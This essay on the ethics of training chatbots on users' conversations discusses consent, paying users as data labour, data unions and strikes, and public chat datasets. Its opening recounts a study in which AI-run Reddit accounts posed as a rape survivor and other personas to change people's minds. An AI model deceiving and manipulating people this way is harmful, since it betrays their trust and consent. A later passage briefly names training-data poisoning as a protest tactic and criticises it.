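University of Zurich researchers experimented on Reddit users without asking them, though the study had an ethics review. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they ran AI-controlled accounts on r/changemyview, a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. According to the forum's moderators, who made the experiment public in April 2025, the accounts posted more than 1,700 comments. In some, the AI posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. For some replies,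 the researchers first used another model to guess the other person's age, gender and politics from their posting history. In a draft paper, they reported that the AI's comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human comments did.

The university said its ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the forum's rules, which banned undisclosed AI comments. The advice was not binding. After the complaints, the university formally warned the lead researcher and promised stricter reviews. Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish the results.

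The researchers could at least argue that telling people would have ruined the experiment. The Belmont Report allows incomplete disclosure when a study truly needs it, the undisclosed risks are no more than minimal, and the researchers plan to debrief participants where appropriate. It distinguishes such studies from those where disclosure would "simply inconvenience the investigator". An AI developer is in the second position because, although some users might type less freely if they knew about the training and others would refuse, it could still train on the chats of those who agreed.

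### Is improving a product research?

Companies can object that research ethics doesn't apply because they are improving a product. Hospitals improve their services all the time without asking every patient for permission.

The Belmont Report contrasts research with "practice", which in medicine means something done solely for the good of a particular patient. When a chatbot redrafts a user's insurance letter, this is like practice, because it is done for the user. Training next year's model on the exchange falls between the two. It isn't practice, because the user already has the letter, and it isn't clearly research, because the developer may not be testing a hypothesis or planning to publish anything.

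Regulators had the same difficulty with hospitals when they revised the Common Rule. According to Hooper Lundy, they considered excluding quality improvement but decided against it because protection would be appropriate for only some of this work. The Facebook experiment shows that a product test can also be research. Kramer and colleagues described it as one of the tests that Facebook runs on its ranking algorithm, yet they published it as evidence about human emotions. When people rate a conversation, Anthropic may use it for both research and training.

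It seems more useful to look at what the company does with the person's information. A company doesn't need consent to fix a failed file upload, just as a hospital doesn't need consent to repair a broken scanner. Keeping someone's medical history to build a new product is much closer to what the consent rules are for, whatever the company calls it.

### Agreeing to uses nobody can describe yet

A developer may not know in 2026 what kind of model it will train in 2029. If consent has to cover specific uses, it is hard to see how anyone could give it in advance.

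Medical researchers had this problem with stored blood and tissue. Scientists who wanted to reuse identifiable samples had to get new consent, obtain a waiver or strip the identifiers. The 2017 revision of the US Common Rule therefore introduced "broad consent", by which people agree to a range of future studies. Researchers must describe the types of research in enough detail that a reasonable person would expect the studies that follow. They must also say what information they may use, whether they may share it, what kinds of institution might work with it and how long they may keep it. That period can be indefinite. Researchers who don't plan to give people details of each study must say so, and must warn them that they might have refused some of the studies had they known.

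A chatbot company could ask for something similar. It could tell users that it wants to train general-purpose models on their chats, that contractors may read some of them, that it will keep them for five years, and that it can't yet say what the models will do. This would perhaps fit on one short screen. Uncertainty about the future is a poor reason not to ask, because the company can be honest about it in the request.

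The rule on refusals is stricter than companies' current practice. If someone refuses broad consent, an ethics board cannot later waive consent to let researchers use that person's identifiable information. OpenAI and Anthropic can train on an entire conversation if the user rates a single response in it, even if that user has opted out of training.

Broad consent stretches the idea of informed agreement. Dittrich and colleagues thought consent for one purpose shouldn't carry over to others, and an agreement to "future models" covers many purposes. A fair compromise might be to ask users again when the purpose changes in a way they wouldn't expect, for example if a company that had trained chatbots on people's conversations wanted to use those conversations to build a tool for screening job applicants.

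### Too many requests and too little understanding

The consent fatigue that CERRE describes is a good argument against asking at the start of every chat, but a weaker one against asking once per account, which is all that broad consent would need. Fatigue could return, though, as more shops, banks and employers add their own assistants and each one asks for consent.

Daniel Solove, an American scholar of privacy law, makes a deeper criticism in *Murky Consent* (2024), arguing that consent to data use is mostly a fiction. He applies this to the US, where companies often treat silence as agreement, and to Europe, where the law expects a clear yes when a company relies on consent. People don't have the time or knowledge to judge the risks, companies steer their choices, and even experts can't foresee what an algorithm will do with the data. Solove would still let companies ask, but would treat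 the answer as "murky consent", which gives them only a weak and limited licence. Companies would also have to respect people's reasonable expectations, act loyally towards them and avoid creating unreasonable risks.

If Solove is right, a click on "I agree" is weak evidence of consent. Companies that train on chats by default have even weaker evidence, because they treat an untouched setting as agreement. Surveys can help answer the separate question of how many users know about the setting.

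Research ethics already protects partly against weak consent. An ethics board has to judge a study's risks as well as its consent form, so a subject's signature can't make a reckless study acceptable. A company that adopted this standard would need a similar check on what it does with chats after users agree. An internal committee might help, but if all its members worked for the company, it would lack the outside member that the Common Rule requires. The members might also find it hard to turn down data their employer wanted.

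### People who appear in someone else's chats

A user might share a hospital bill that belongs to their mother. Even if the user reads the whole consent request and agrees to training, their mother hasn't agreed. The same is true of anyone else the user writes about, such as a spouse or a colleague.

Asking users first doesn't obtain consent from the other people they mention, which is a serious gap in the case for asking first. Under the Common Rule, a human subject is someone about whom an investigator obtains information, so a user's identifiable spouse could qualify without ever having opened the chatbot. Dittrich and colleagues likewise wrote that one person's consent does not imply the consent of other members of a group. But a company can't ask everyone its users mention, because it often couldn't identify them, and contacting them might reveal, for example, that a wife had asked about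 divorce.

An ethics board would probably waive the need for consent from some of the people a user mentions. It could reasonably find the risk minimal when a user mentions an aunt's recipe, but not when a user describes a brother's psychosis in enough detail for the family to recognise him. A company could similarly remove other people's names, leave out chats about their health or legal troubles, and let users hold back a single conversation without changing their general setting. These measures would be just as necessary under an opt-out rule, and paying the user wouldn't replace them. An opt-in rule adds the danger that the company will treat the user's agreement as permission to use information about everyone mentioned in the chat.

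People discuss their families with friends, doctors and lawyers without asking permission, and they could hardly get advice otherwise. They should be free to do the same with a chatbot. But these listeners normally use what they hear to help the person who is asking. A woman can reasonably tell a chatbot about her husband's drinking to find out what to do about it, but it's much harder to see how she could give the company permission, on his behalf, to keep her account for five years and train a model on it.

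## The case for paying users

A user's permission allows a company to train on a conversation, but it doesn't settle whether the company should pay for it. In the 2010s a small group of writers, mostly economists and technologists, argued that people who supply data for AI are doing unpaid work. They had search engines and social media in mind, but much of what they wrote applies to chatbots too.

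### Data as labour

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and virtual reality pioneer, proposed in his popular book *Who Owns the Future?* (2013) that companies "pay people for information gleaned from them" whenever it proves valuable. One example was data that helps a robot sound natural in conversation. Lanier argued that people should be paid because the data wouldn't exist without them.

Lanier was mainly worried about jobs. Recorded music used to support a large middle class, but once it became a network service, most of the money went to whoever ran the network. Lanier thought the same could happen to surgery. Robots would still have to learn from people, but those people might earn nothing from what the robots learned.

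In their book *Radical Markets* (2018), Eric Posner, a law professor, and Glen Weyl, an economist then at Microsoft, turned this into an argument about markets. The same year, Weyl and Lanier wrote a short paper on the idea, *Should We Treat Data as Labor?*, with Arrieta Ibarra, Goff and one other researcher. They wrote that companies now treat data as capital, a by-product of consumption that they can collect and own. If companies treated it as labour, it would belong to users and earn them an income.

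The first of the argument's three premises is that users produce something valuable. Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues accept that computing power, programmers and record-keeping also matter, but they doubt that the users' fair share is negligible. A model learns less and less from each extra example, but they argue that more data also lets models attempt harder tasks, which may be worth more. They admit that nobody had measured this when they wrote.

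The second premise is that a few buyers hold the bargaining power. Economists call a market with one dominant buyer a monopsony. Such a buyer can pay less than the work is worth if people still supply it. How much less depends on the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which supply rises when pay rises by 1%. At an elasticity of 1, a monopsonist that maximises profit pays half of what the work adds to its revenue, and at lower elasticities it pays less. Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues cite an experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small online jobs, in which researchers varied wages at random and found elasticities well below 1. Their own early estimates were lower still for a Microsoft programme that gives people loyalty points for searching with Bing.

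Finally, they argue that developers get too little data, and of poor quality, when they don't pay for it. The people with the most useful knowledge often expect payment, and firms won't share their internal records for free. So developers pay annotators who lack the context, or try to get feedback from people who are using a free service for something else. The user with the hospital bill, for example, has no reason to tell the company which insurer is the right one.

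The Bing result gives some reason to doubt this last premise. If people hardly search more when Microsoft offers more points, Microsoft can underpay them, but paying them more would produce few extra searches. Higher pay might still improve the quality of the data, which the number of searches doesn't measure. Chatbots have also improved enormously since 2018 without general payments to users, partly because developers pay annotators. This weakens the claim that developers must pay users to make good models, though it doesn't show that the users' share is fair.

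### Which kinds of use look like work

Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues apply the idea of data as labour to people who merely let a company see what they do, people who make an extra effort to correct a machine translation, and people who label data for a living. A chatbot user can do something close to all three within a few minutes.

Whether producing data counts as work depends partly on what "work" means. In *Is Data Labor?*, the philosopher Jonker (2024) compares an investment analyst who plays a video game to relax with a professional player practising the same move in the same game. If their families call them to dinner, only the professional can reasonably answer that he is working. Jonker concludes that people call an activity work when it takes priority over other activities and when its importance and the effort it takes deserve pay. Producing most data doesn't meet this standard.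 For example, a professor typing search terms for a paper is working for a university, but few people would think the professor was also working for the search engine.

People generally ask chatbots questions for their own purposes. Someone who asks for a letter to an insurer wants the letter, and would have asked for it even if the company didn't keep a copy of the conversation.

Corrections are harder to classify. A user who tells the model that its draft letter names the wrong insurer still mainly wants a better letter. But the user could also fix the name by hand and close the window, and the company would learn nothing. Going back to explain the mistake would be a favour to the company, which payment might encourage.

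Of the ways users supply training data, choosing between two answers on request is the closest to work. The user asked for one answer but has to read two because the developer wants a comparison. Annotators earn wages for the same judgement. The user may get a better answer this way, but an annotator might also find an answer useful and would still be paid.

Jonker thinks users' weak bargaining position is a better reason to treat data as labour than its resemblance to a job. Labour law protects workers because most people need a wage, an employer can usually replace one worker more easily than the worker can replace the job, and the employer decides many of the details after the contract is signed. Internet users similarly depend on online services, losing one of them makes no noticeable difference to a platform, and the company can find new uses for their data later. Jonker thinks more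 competition wouldn't change this much, since even a small platform can do without any one person.

This argument is persuasive about bargaining power, but it supports data unions, which would bargain for users as a group, better than it supports paying individuals. Jonker puts the value of one more person's data at very close to zero. If that is right, even a fair market would pay that person very little. The comparison with employment is also weaker for chatbots that let people opt out of training, because a user who does so can still use the chatbot, while a worker who refuses to work loses the wage.

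### Two lawsuits over unpaid digital work

American courts have heard few cases about unpaid data. The best known concerned reCAPTCHA, Google's test for telling people from automated programs. The test sometimes showed two distorted words. Google already knew the first and used it for security. The second was a word its software couldn't read in a scanned book, newspaper or photograph. Google showed that word to several people until their answers agreed, then used the transcription in its own services or for paying clients such as the *New York Times*.

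Gabriela Rojas-Lozano had to type two such words when she opened a Gmail account in 2014. She sued on behalf of users, arguing that Google had got free labour from them by hiding the purpose of the second word. Magistrate Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley dismissed the case without letting her amend it. In *Rojas-Lozano v. Google, Inc.*, Corley (2016) found that Rojas-Lozano had not claimed she would have refused to type the word if she had known its purpose, and her lawyer admitted he had never asked her. Corley also wrote that "Google's profit is not Plaintiff's damage" and that no reasonable consumer would expect pay for a few seconds of typing. She weighed that time against the benefits of a free email account and improvements to Google Books and Maps.

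Rojas-Lozano relied on consumer protection law and unjust enrichment rather than a direct wage claim. She argued that California has a public policy that people should be paid for their work, but Corley answered that the wage laws she cited protect employees and that Rojas-Lozano had never been one. Corley also held that reCAPTCHA was neither a good nor a service under one of the consumer statutes. In *Google Can Derive Undisclosed Economic Benefits From CAPTCHAs*, Goldman (2016) found this holding odd because it leaves some dealings between companies and customers outside the usual rules, and he predicted that other defendants would cite it.

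A chatbot user could argue that their case differs from Rojas-Lozano's in two ways. Many people would act differently if they knew about training, as those who opt out already do, and a long conversation takes more than a few seconds. But most chatbot users have a weaker claim to payment for their effort than Rojas-Lozano had. She typed the second word only for Google's benefit, while users have ordinary chats for their own purposes, and only a request to compare two answers asks for similar extra work.

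The volunteers who sued AOL had a better claim. In the 1990s AOL, then a leading American internet provider, relied on thousands of "community leaders" to host chat rooms and watch over message boards. AOL trained them, expected them to work shifts and file reports, and gave them free or cheaper accounts. Former volunteers sued in 1999, arguing that they were employees and that AOL owed them the minimum wage. AOL argued that they had volunteered, but under federal wage law, whether someone is an employee depends on how the arrangement works in practice, not on what it is called. In 2006 a federal judge in New York let the case go ahead. AOL settled in 2010, reportedly for $15 million, so no court ruled on whether the volunteers had been employees.

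### Would a chatbot user count as an employee?

The Fair Labor Standards Act, the main federal wage law, defines "employ" very broadly, as to "suffer or permit" someone to work. Courts narrow this definition by looking at "economic reality", including how much the company controls the work, whether the person can make a profit or loss, what each side has invested, how lasting the relationship is, how much skill the work takes, and whether the work is central to the business. When the person is unpaid, courts also consider whether the person expected something in return and who mainly benefited.

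The Supreme Court has ruled both for and against treating unpaid people as employees. In 1947 it held that railway trainees were not employees, because they were training for their own benefit and the railway gained no immediate advantage from them. In 1985 it held that people who worked in a religious foundation's businesses were employees, even though they insisted they wanted no wages. They had worked for long periods expecting food, clothing and shelter, which the Court treated as wages in another form.

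A court would very probably find that a chatbot user is not the company's employee. The company sets no hours and gives no instructions, and the user expects an answer, benefits from it straight away, and can usually keep the service without contributing any data. Goldman's post also lists a decision that people who write reviews on Yelp aren't its employees. In the user's favour, training data is central to an AI developer's business, and the 1985 case shows that a benefit such as free access could in principle count as pay. Classing the user as an independent contractor wouldn't help, because a contractor is owed only what the company agreed to pay.

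Corley's remark about a few seconds of work now has less legal support in California than it did. She relied partly on a federal doctrine that lets employers ignore trifling amounts of time, and in 2018 the California Supreme Court declined to apply that doctrine to a Starbucks worker who regularly spent several minutes closing the shop after clocking out. However, that decision helps only people who are already employees.

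A company could still create an employment relationship by accident. If it recruited users to compare answers for four hours a week, trained them and gave them a free subscription, they would look a lot like AOL's volunteers. Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues accept that existing labour law is poorly suited to data that people produce while using a product or service, and they want governments to adapt the law.

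### Payment in kind and work done for oneself

CERRE's currency argument, that users already receive the service in exchange for their data, is also the simplest objection to paying them. Posner and Weyl partly concede the point. They write that data wages may be zero or, more precisely, the value that users get from the service. Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues call the exchange a barter and acknowledge that users gain a great deal from free digital services.

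They object that the barter ignores what each person contributes. Someone who carefully explains why a drug dose is wrong gets the same chatbot as someone who types nonsense. In *On cultural monopsonies and data-as-labor*, Posner compares this arrangement to housework. Wives in traditional marriages were also paid in kind, in a rough sense, but they didn't receive what their work would have earned in a market. Posner argues that custom can hold pay down as effectively as a dominant buyer, by persuading people that what they do isn't really work.

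The comparison with housework is useful, but it goes too far for ordinary chatbot use. Housework took up much of a woman's life and often left her without an income of her own, whereas asking a chatbot for a recipe doesn't keep anyone from a career. The comparison fits better when someone spends an evening correcting a model's answers in a language the developer has neglected.

Another objection to paying users is that they are pursuing their own ends. Posner responds with the example of amateurs playing softball in a park. Spectators don't pay them, and most people would think it rude if the players asked. Yet professionals earn money for doing the same thing, so enjoying an activity can't rule out payment. Posner thinks paying the amateurs, if it were practical, would draw better players to the park.

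People can deserve pay for something they do for fun, but it doesn't follow that a company has to pay for what they would do anyway. Payment can't produce more letters to hospitals if patients already write them whenever they get a bill. It could produce more careful feedback, since many users now close the window as soon as they have what they need. The efficiency argument therefore supports paying for corrections and comparisons much more than paying for questions, and the case for paying for questions has to rely on fairness instead.

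### Who would take the money

If a company offered ten dollars a month for permission to train on a person's chats, a well-paid lawyer might turn it down, while someone behind on the rent might find it hard to refuse. The company would then train mostly on the private chats of people who needed the money. The current defaults cover both subscribers and free users, so wealth has less effect on whose chats companies use than it would if they paid for permission.

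Hibbard (2019) responded to Lanier in a letter titled *We Should Be Paid To Not Interact With the Internet*. Hibbard worried that payment would encourage people, especially those who had lost their jobs to AI, to interact with AI systems more, which would give the systems' owners more material for predicting and controlling society.

Defenders can answer that poor people already give up their data without pay, so banning payment would deny them an income without protecting their privacy. This is a fair reply to anyone who accepts the present default. It's less effective against people who would rather companies asked first and paid nothing, since under that rule nobody has a financial reason to say yes.

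Research ethicists call this kind of pressure undue inducement, meaning an offer so attractive that it leads people to accept risks they would otherwise think unreasonable. Ethics boards don't object to payment itself. The *ThoughtTrace* team paid its participants, and Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues (2025) had board approval for *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work*, which paid creative workers €30 for an hour-long interview about AI training. But the Belmont Report warns that an ordinarily acceptable offer may become undue when someone is especially vulnerable.

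Small payments for chats probably wouldn't overwhelm most people's judgement. The greater danger is how the company calculates them. A research participant usually earns the same for an hour however much they reveal. If a company paid more for conversations that taught its model more, it might pay extra for a detailed account of an illness, or of a husband's drinking. It could avoid this by paying a flat rate and leaving out sensitive chats. It would also need to preserve some rights that users can't sell. Jonker points out that if people simply owned their data, most would sell it or give it away and be in much the same position as now, and notes that European law gives people data rights they can't sign away.

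### Goodwill and filler

Some people are happy to help improve a chatbot for free, and paying them could make them less willing. In a review of Lanier's book, the critic Evgeny Morozov objected that far more people write for Wikipedia as a charity than would write for it as a business. When Been (2013) raised this objection in *Jaron Lanier wants to build a new middle class on micropayments*, Lanier answered that the money would pass directly between people, not through a central company. That might preserve some of Wikipedia's spirit, but it doesn't help with a chatbot, because the developer collects the data.

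The objection also has less force here because many chatbot users have never made a decision about training, so it isn't clear how much goodwill there is to lose. Wikipedia's authors, by contrast, know they are contributing to something and can see the result. The risk is more serious where people do volunteer. Gao, Cruxên and colleagues (2026) ran workshops in which journalists and activists labelled news reports on violence against women. Their paper, *Reimagining Data Work*, describes a tension between rewarding this labour and keeping the relationship from becoming a mere transaction.

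Payment would also attract people who only want the money. Users paid per conversation could have another chatbot write their questions, and users paid per comparison could pick the left-hand answer every time. Google guarded against careless typing in reCAPTCHA by waiting until several people agreed, but this works only when there is a single right answer that strangers can see. Nobody else can confirm that a letter named the wrong insurer, or that one user preferred the shorter draft. Posner and Weyl would have data unions check quality. A developer could also pay only for feedback it requested, which would make fraud easier to spot but leave most conversations unpaid.

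### Wages, royalties, discounts and dividends

People who agree that users deserve something may still want different forms of payment. A wage, or a fixed fee per task, suits comparisons best, because the company can define the task and knows when the user has finished it. It suits ordinary chats badly, because someone would have to decide whether an hour spent chatting about football counted as an hour's work. In *Should we treat data as labor?*, their Brookings Institution summary of the 2018 paper, Lanier and Weyl mention a "minimum data wage" but leave open how it would work for people who enjoy the activity.

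Lanier's original plan was closer to royalties. In the interview with Been, he describes a translator who receives small payments for as long as an automatic translation program uses their phrases. Over a lifetime, these payments might add up to some wealth. *Data Dignity and the Inversion of AI* (Lanier, 2023) applies the idea to large AI models and proposes calculating whose contributions most influenced a given result. Nobody has a way to do this for a single chat that is reliable and takes little computation.

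Royalties also conflict with privacy. To pay someone years later, a company has to keep a record of which conversations were theirs, and Anthropic removes that link before training. Public credit conflicts with privacy too. Kyi and colleagues cite research showing that creative workers will give up some money to have their names on their work, but a person who has told a chatbot about a debt or an illness will usually not want to be named.

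A discount is much easier to run. The company charges people less, or gives them more use, if they share their chats. OpenAI's free tokens for organisations that share data already work much like this. But a discount for sharing can be hard to tell from a penalty for refusing. A company that raised its price from $20 to $30 and then took $10 off for everyone who allowed training could call this payment, though contributors would still pay $20 and anyone who wanted privacy would pay $10 more than before.

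A general dividend would avoid most of these difficulties. The government or the industry would pay everyone an equal share of what AI companies earn from data, whether or not their own chats were used. In 2019 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, called for a "data dividend" of some kind, and Noema's *Data As Labor* reported that a task force was working out what it might mean. Nobody would have to trace conversations or sell their privacy, and padding chats with filler would earn nothing. The money would also reach people who appear in other users' chats, such as the husband whose wife asked about his drinking. But someone who spent an hour correcting a model would get no more than someone who had never used one. The dividend would in effect be a tax on AI companies for the benefit of the public, which people could support even if they didn't think data was labour.

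## The case for collective terms

A dividend would settle who gets the money but not what companies may do with the chats. Some scholars think people should decide together whether and how companies may train on their data. They think neither a consent setting nor a payment to each user suits this data, because it is valuable, and sometimes harmful, mainly in bulk.

### What one person's chats reveal about others

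*A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (Viljoen, 2021) argues that technology companies collect data mainly to learn how people resemble one another. They can then apply what they learn to anyone with the same features, including people who never shared any data. If a thousand patients let a developer train on their disputes with an insurer, the resulting model might write better letters for every patient. But an insurer might also use it to predict which patients will give up, which would hurt those who refused training as well as those who agreed. The people who refused would have no complaint under a consent rule, because nobody used their data.

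Viljoen calls the relation between a person and the company that collects their data vertical, and the relation among people with shared features horizontal. Privacy law deals almost entirely with the vertical relation, and so do proposals to strengthen consent or pay individuals. Viljoen wants democratic institutions that can weigh the interests of everyone affected. These institutions could forbid some uses of data and encourage others that benefit the public.

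This theory suits advertising and policing, where companies and governments use data to sort people, better than it suits a chatbot that learns to write clearer letters. It also doesn't replace individual rights, because some harms fall on one person, such as a patient whom a reviewer recognises from a hospital bill.

*Community by Design* (2025) cites economists who found that people's bargaining power falls when their data is correlated. Once a developer has a few hundred patients' accounts of disputes with the same insurer, it has little reason to offer the next patient anything. Each person who accepts a low price makes it harder for similar people to get a higher one.

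### Withholding data together

A single refusal has almost no effect on a model because models learn less from each extra example. Suppose a model's error rate is proportional to n^(−0.1), where n is the number of users whose chats it learns from. The exponent is invented, but error rates typically follow a curve of this shape. If one user in 100 million refuses, the error rate rises by about one part in a billion. If 30% refuse, it rises by 3.6%, and about 61% would have to refuse for it to rise by 10%.

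*Data Strikes* (Vincent, Hecht and Sen, 2019) simulated coordinated refusals by deleting strikers' ratings from a set of a million film ratings by 6,040 people, then retraining a program that recommends films. With all the data, the program ranked 77.4% of users' favourites at the top. After a strike by 30% of users, it still ranked 76.7% of them there.

The drop matters more than its size suggests, because a list based only on average ratings did almost as well as the full program. The strike eliminated 50.2% of the benefit that personal recommendations provided over that list. A strike by 37.5% of users reduced the program's accuracy to that of a method from 1999. In a dataset with 20 times as many ratings, a 30% strike eliminated 37.0% of the benefit.

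Much of this damage fell on the strikers, who got generic recommendations because the program no longer had their ratings. Users who kept sharing lost 25.4% of the benefit in the smaller dataset and only 4.2% in the larger one. These lower figures apply better to chatbots, since someone who opts out of training still gets the same model as everyone else. A developer can also replace missing chats with work from annotators. A chatbot user therefore loses very little by striking, but the strike probably puts little pressure on the company either. Users would exert more pressure by leaving. When 30% of the simulated users stopped using the service, the share of favourites it found fell to 53.9%.

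Strikes by similar people had more concentrated effects. When half the women struck, the program's results worsened by 0.38% for the other women and by 0.09% for everyone else. For horror fans, the effect on the rest of the group was about seven times the effect on everyone else. A strike by Welsh speakers might therefore be noticeable where a random strike of the same size was not, but mostly to other Welsh speakers.

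Users of online services have organised protests. casilli.fr's *Why Facebook users’ “strikes” don’t work (and how can we fix them)?* (2018) describes a 2009 users' strike against the terms of Tuenti, a Spanish social network, and a 2015 revolt on Reddit over the dismissal of an employee. Other users of a social network can see that something is wrong during such a protest, whereas only an AI company can see how many of its users have switched off training.

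*Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes two other tactics. One is poisoning, or deliberately supplying false data. In experiments the paper cites, altering 3% or less of the training examples could noticeably change a model's classifications. But users who gave a thumbs-up to wrong drug doses would endanger other patients and might break the law. If the company detected and deleted the false ratings, the protest would amount to an ordinary strike.

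The other tactic is to give data to a competitor. Vincent and Hecht (2021) tested this in *Can “Conscious Data Contribution” Help Users to Exert “Data Leverage” Against Technology Companies?*, using two recommendation tasks, one image recognition task and one task in detecting abusive comments. They measured how much of the gap between a small company and a large one was closed as (S − B)/(L − B), where S and L are the two companies' scores and B is the score with almost no data. If B is 50%, L is 100% and S is 70%, the small company has closed 40% of the gap. When 20% of users shared their data, the small company closed at least 80% of the gap in all four tasks, and 5% of users were enough to close half. When 30% of users shared their data, also deleting it from the large company added at most five percentage points.

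The models were small, and a rival to OpenAI would need enormous computing power as well as chats. Still, the results suggest that a minority of users can do more by giving their data to someone else than by withholding it.

### Who would negotiate

*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes that trusted organisations negotiate with AI companies on behalf of large groups of people. The paper mainly concerns journalists, researchers and artists, but it also includes chatbot users' records. Besides payment, the organisations could negotiate limits on how companies use the data and requirements to report that use.

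Posner and Weyl's data union would resemble a trade union. Members would presumably elect officers, who would negotiate with the developer and could call a strike. A deal would bind people while they remained members, and they would receive the money.

A data cooperative is a member-owned organisation that holds copies of its members' data. The members decide, usually with one vote each, which developers may train on the data, and they share any surplus. Chatbot users could start one by exporting their histories. But the chatbot company would keep its own copy, so it would have no reason to pay the cooperative unless members also opted out of training.

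A data trust leaves decisions to trustees, who have a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act in members' interests. Members would transfer their legal rights over their data to the trustees, whose decisions would bind them all. The trust's terms would determine whether members were paid. A trust for patients, for example, might refuse all commercial training and earn nothing. A trust would suit people who don't have time to study training terms, which Solove thinks is nearly everyone.

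Of these arrangements, only sector agreements have a substantial record. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes the Writers Guild of America's 2023 agreement, which bars studios from requiring writers to use AI and from using AI-generated text to reduce writers' pay or credit. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA negotiated consent and payment for digital replicas. Unions and employers decide such terms, and any payment goes to the workers. The terms generally cover everyone working under the contract, including those who voted against it.

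Those agreements deal with employers' use of AI, not with training on workers' chats. But when a hospital buys business accounts from OpenAI, its staff already get a kind of collective terms, because management agrees to one contract that covers everyone. OpenAI doesn't train on their chats by default. A nurses' union could ask for a say in that contract, but someone using a personal account at home has no employer to negotiate with.

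A public dividend would reach those users too, but legislators would set its terms, and the levy would bind every developer.

*Community by Design* suggests forming such bodies around communities, with each person belonging to several. A Welsh-speaking nurse might belong to one for nurses and another for Welsh speakers. That would help with correlated data, because people whose chats could replace one another's would bargain together.

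### Why data unions struggle

Northwestern University's *what if we could check big tech* (2021) named the Data Dividend Project and the Data Dividend Initiative among the groups trying to make collective action over data easier. In 2025, Vincent, Prewitt and Li were still urging consumers and communities to start organising. Data unions have made little progress, probably for several reasons.

The sums per person are small. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) paid participants $5 each for their ChatGPT conversations. Participants had an average of 461 conversations, so the price was about a cent per conversation. A union that negotiated the same price with a developer and kept a tenth would have 50 cents per member for running costs.

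Another problem is free-riding, which *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) lists among the classic obstacles to this kind of action. If a union wins stricter limits on what a developer does with chats, people who never joined will probably benefit too. Yet the union needs many members, since the simulations suggest that small strikes achieve little. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) likewise found that a group's size mattered more in a recommendation task than how similar its members were.

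Users also have less legal support than employees. American employers have to bargain with a union that their workers have chosen, but an AI company can ignore a union of its users. American antitrust law exempts trade unions, but users are very probably not employees, so they might count as a cartel if they agreed on a price. Vincent and colleagues want governments to provide a "safe harbor" from antitrust claims. They prefer bargaining to detailed regulation, partly because AI companies have so much political influence, but the companies could also use that influence to block the legal protection that bargaining needs.

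### Whether a majority may bind a dissenter

If members can leave whenever they dislike a decision, a developer can wait out a strike or offer some members a separate deal. But barring them from leaving lets the majority decide what happens to other people's private conversations.

Viljoen's theory gives some support to binding dissenters to collective terms. A patient who sells her chats affects others who resemble her, so her choice isn't purely private. People accept similar limits elsewhere. For example, a worker can't undercut a union contract by offering to work for less.

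But a vote to release chats can harm dissenters more than a vote to withhold them. Someone who has written about a psychotic episode loses far more if the majority publishes the conversation than someone who wanted $5 loses if the majority refuses to sell. A reasonable rule would let the majority forbid uses and set minimum terms, but let each person keep their own chats out. Dissenters would still lose some freedom to sell.

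Majorities can also neglect small groups. A union of all chatbot users might accept more money for everyone in return for giving up protections that matter mainly to people with a rare disease. Separate bodies for different communities would reduce this danger, but each would have less bargaining power.

### Giving conversations to everyone

Users can also avoid bargaining by giving their conversations to a public collection. Any researcher or small developer can then learn from them, so contributors benefit from public research and, perhaps, better open models.

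WildChat is the best-known example. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, put two free chatbots based on OpenAI's models on the website Hugging Face, where people could use them without an account. According to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), the institute asked users twice to consent to the collection and public release of their conversations. Users traded their data directly for access, but they knew the terms before typing anything.

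The first release of WildChat contained a million conversations. The largest public version, WildChat-4.8M, runs from April 2023 to July 2025 and leaves out chats flagged as toxic (*Worth the Wait?*, 2026). Karnam and colleagues counted 4,743,336 conversations from about 2.6 million users, nearly 95% of whom had only one. Users gave no ratings, so any feedback in the collection is implicit.

*The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) describes a browser extension that records users' conversations on ChatGPT and several open platforms. Users install it and accept terms explaining that their chats will become public. A banner shows when the extension is recording and lets them pause it. Each chat stays on the user's computer for 24 hours, during which the user can rate or delete it. It then goes to the project's server, where a program removes names, addresses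 and phone numbers.

ShareLM users opt in to the whole arrangement and can then opt out of sharing individual conversations. This spares them repeated requests, but someone who forgets to check for a day may publish something they meant to delete. In a trial with ten people, half used the window for rating or deleting chats.

The ShareLM collection held more than 2.3 million conversations in 2024, mostly from existing datasets such as WildChat. Don-Yehiya and colleagues admitted that the ShareLM extension still had few users. Two similar projects were already inactive. One, ShareGPT, had collected over 400,000 conversations and published 90,000 before its data connection closed.

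People may be willing to donate their chats even when few do. *Trust by Context, Not by Design?* (Wildemann and Ambach, 2026) reports a Swiss experiment with a chatbot about ballot initiatives, in which 91.7% of 205 participants agreed to donate their chats to an open-source model. They had already used the chatbot and only had to answer a question, whereas ShareLM's contributors have to find and install an extension.

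### Public release and private training

A public collection exposes contributors to more readers than private training does. OpenAI's staff may read some users' chats, but anyone who meets a collection's terms can download all of it, search it for a name and keep a copy. Don-Yehiya and colleagues let contributors ask to have a published conversation removed, but nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded. The same is true of *ThoughtTrace*. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also say that nobody should assume shared text is fully anonymous. WildChat's creators took steps to remove further personal information from its chats after researchers alerted them to it.

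How a project recruits people can make this worse. *Trust No Bot* (2024) notes that WildChat may have encouraged people to use it for sensitive or forbidden tasks. If so, some of the people who most needed privacy put their chats in a public dataset.

WildChat's users agreed to publication, while many users of commercial chatbots have never looked at the training setting. A conversation that someone agrees to publish in one way can also end up published in another. *sharetrawl*, a dataset updated in September 2026, contains 244,484 conversations that people had made public through share links on nine platforms. Someone who sends a friend such a link may not expect the conversation to end up in a research dataset. The dataset's maintainers require researchers to delete a conversation if told that it has been removed, but have to rely on them to comply.

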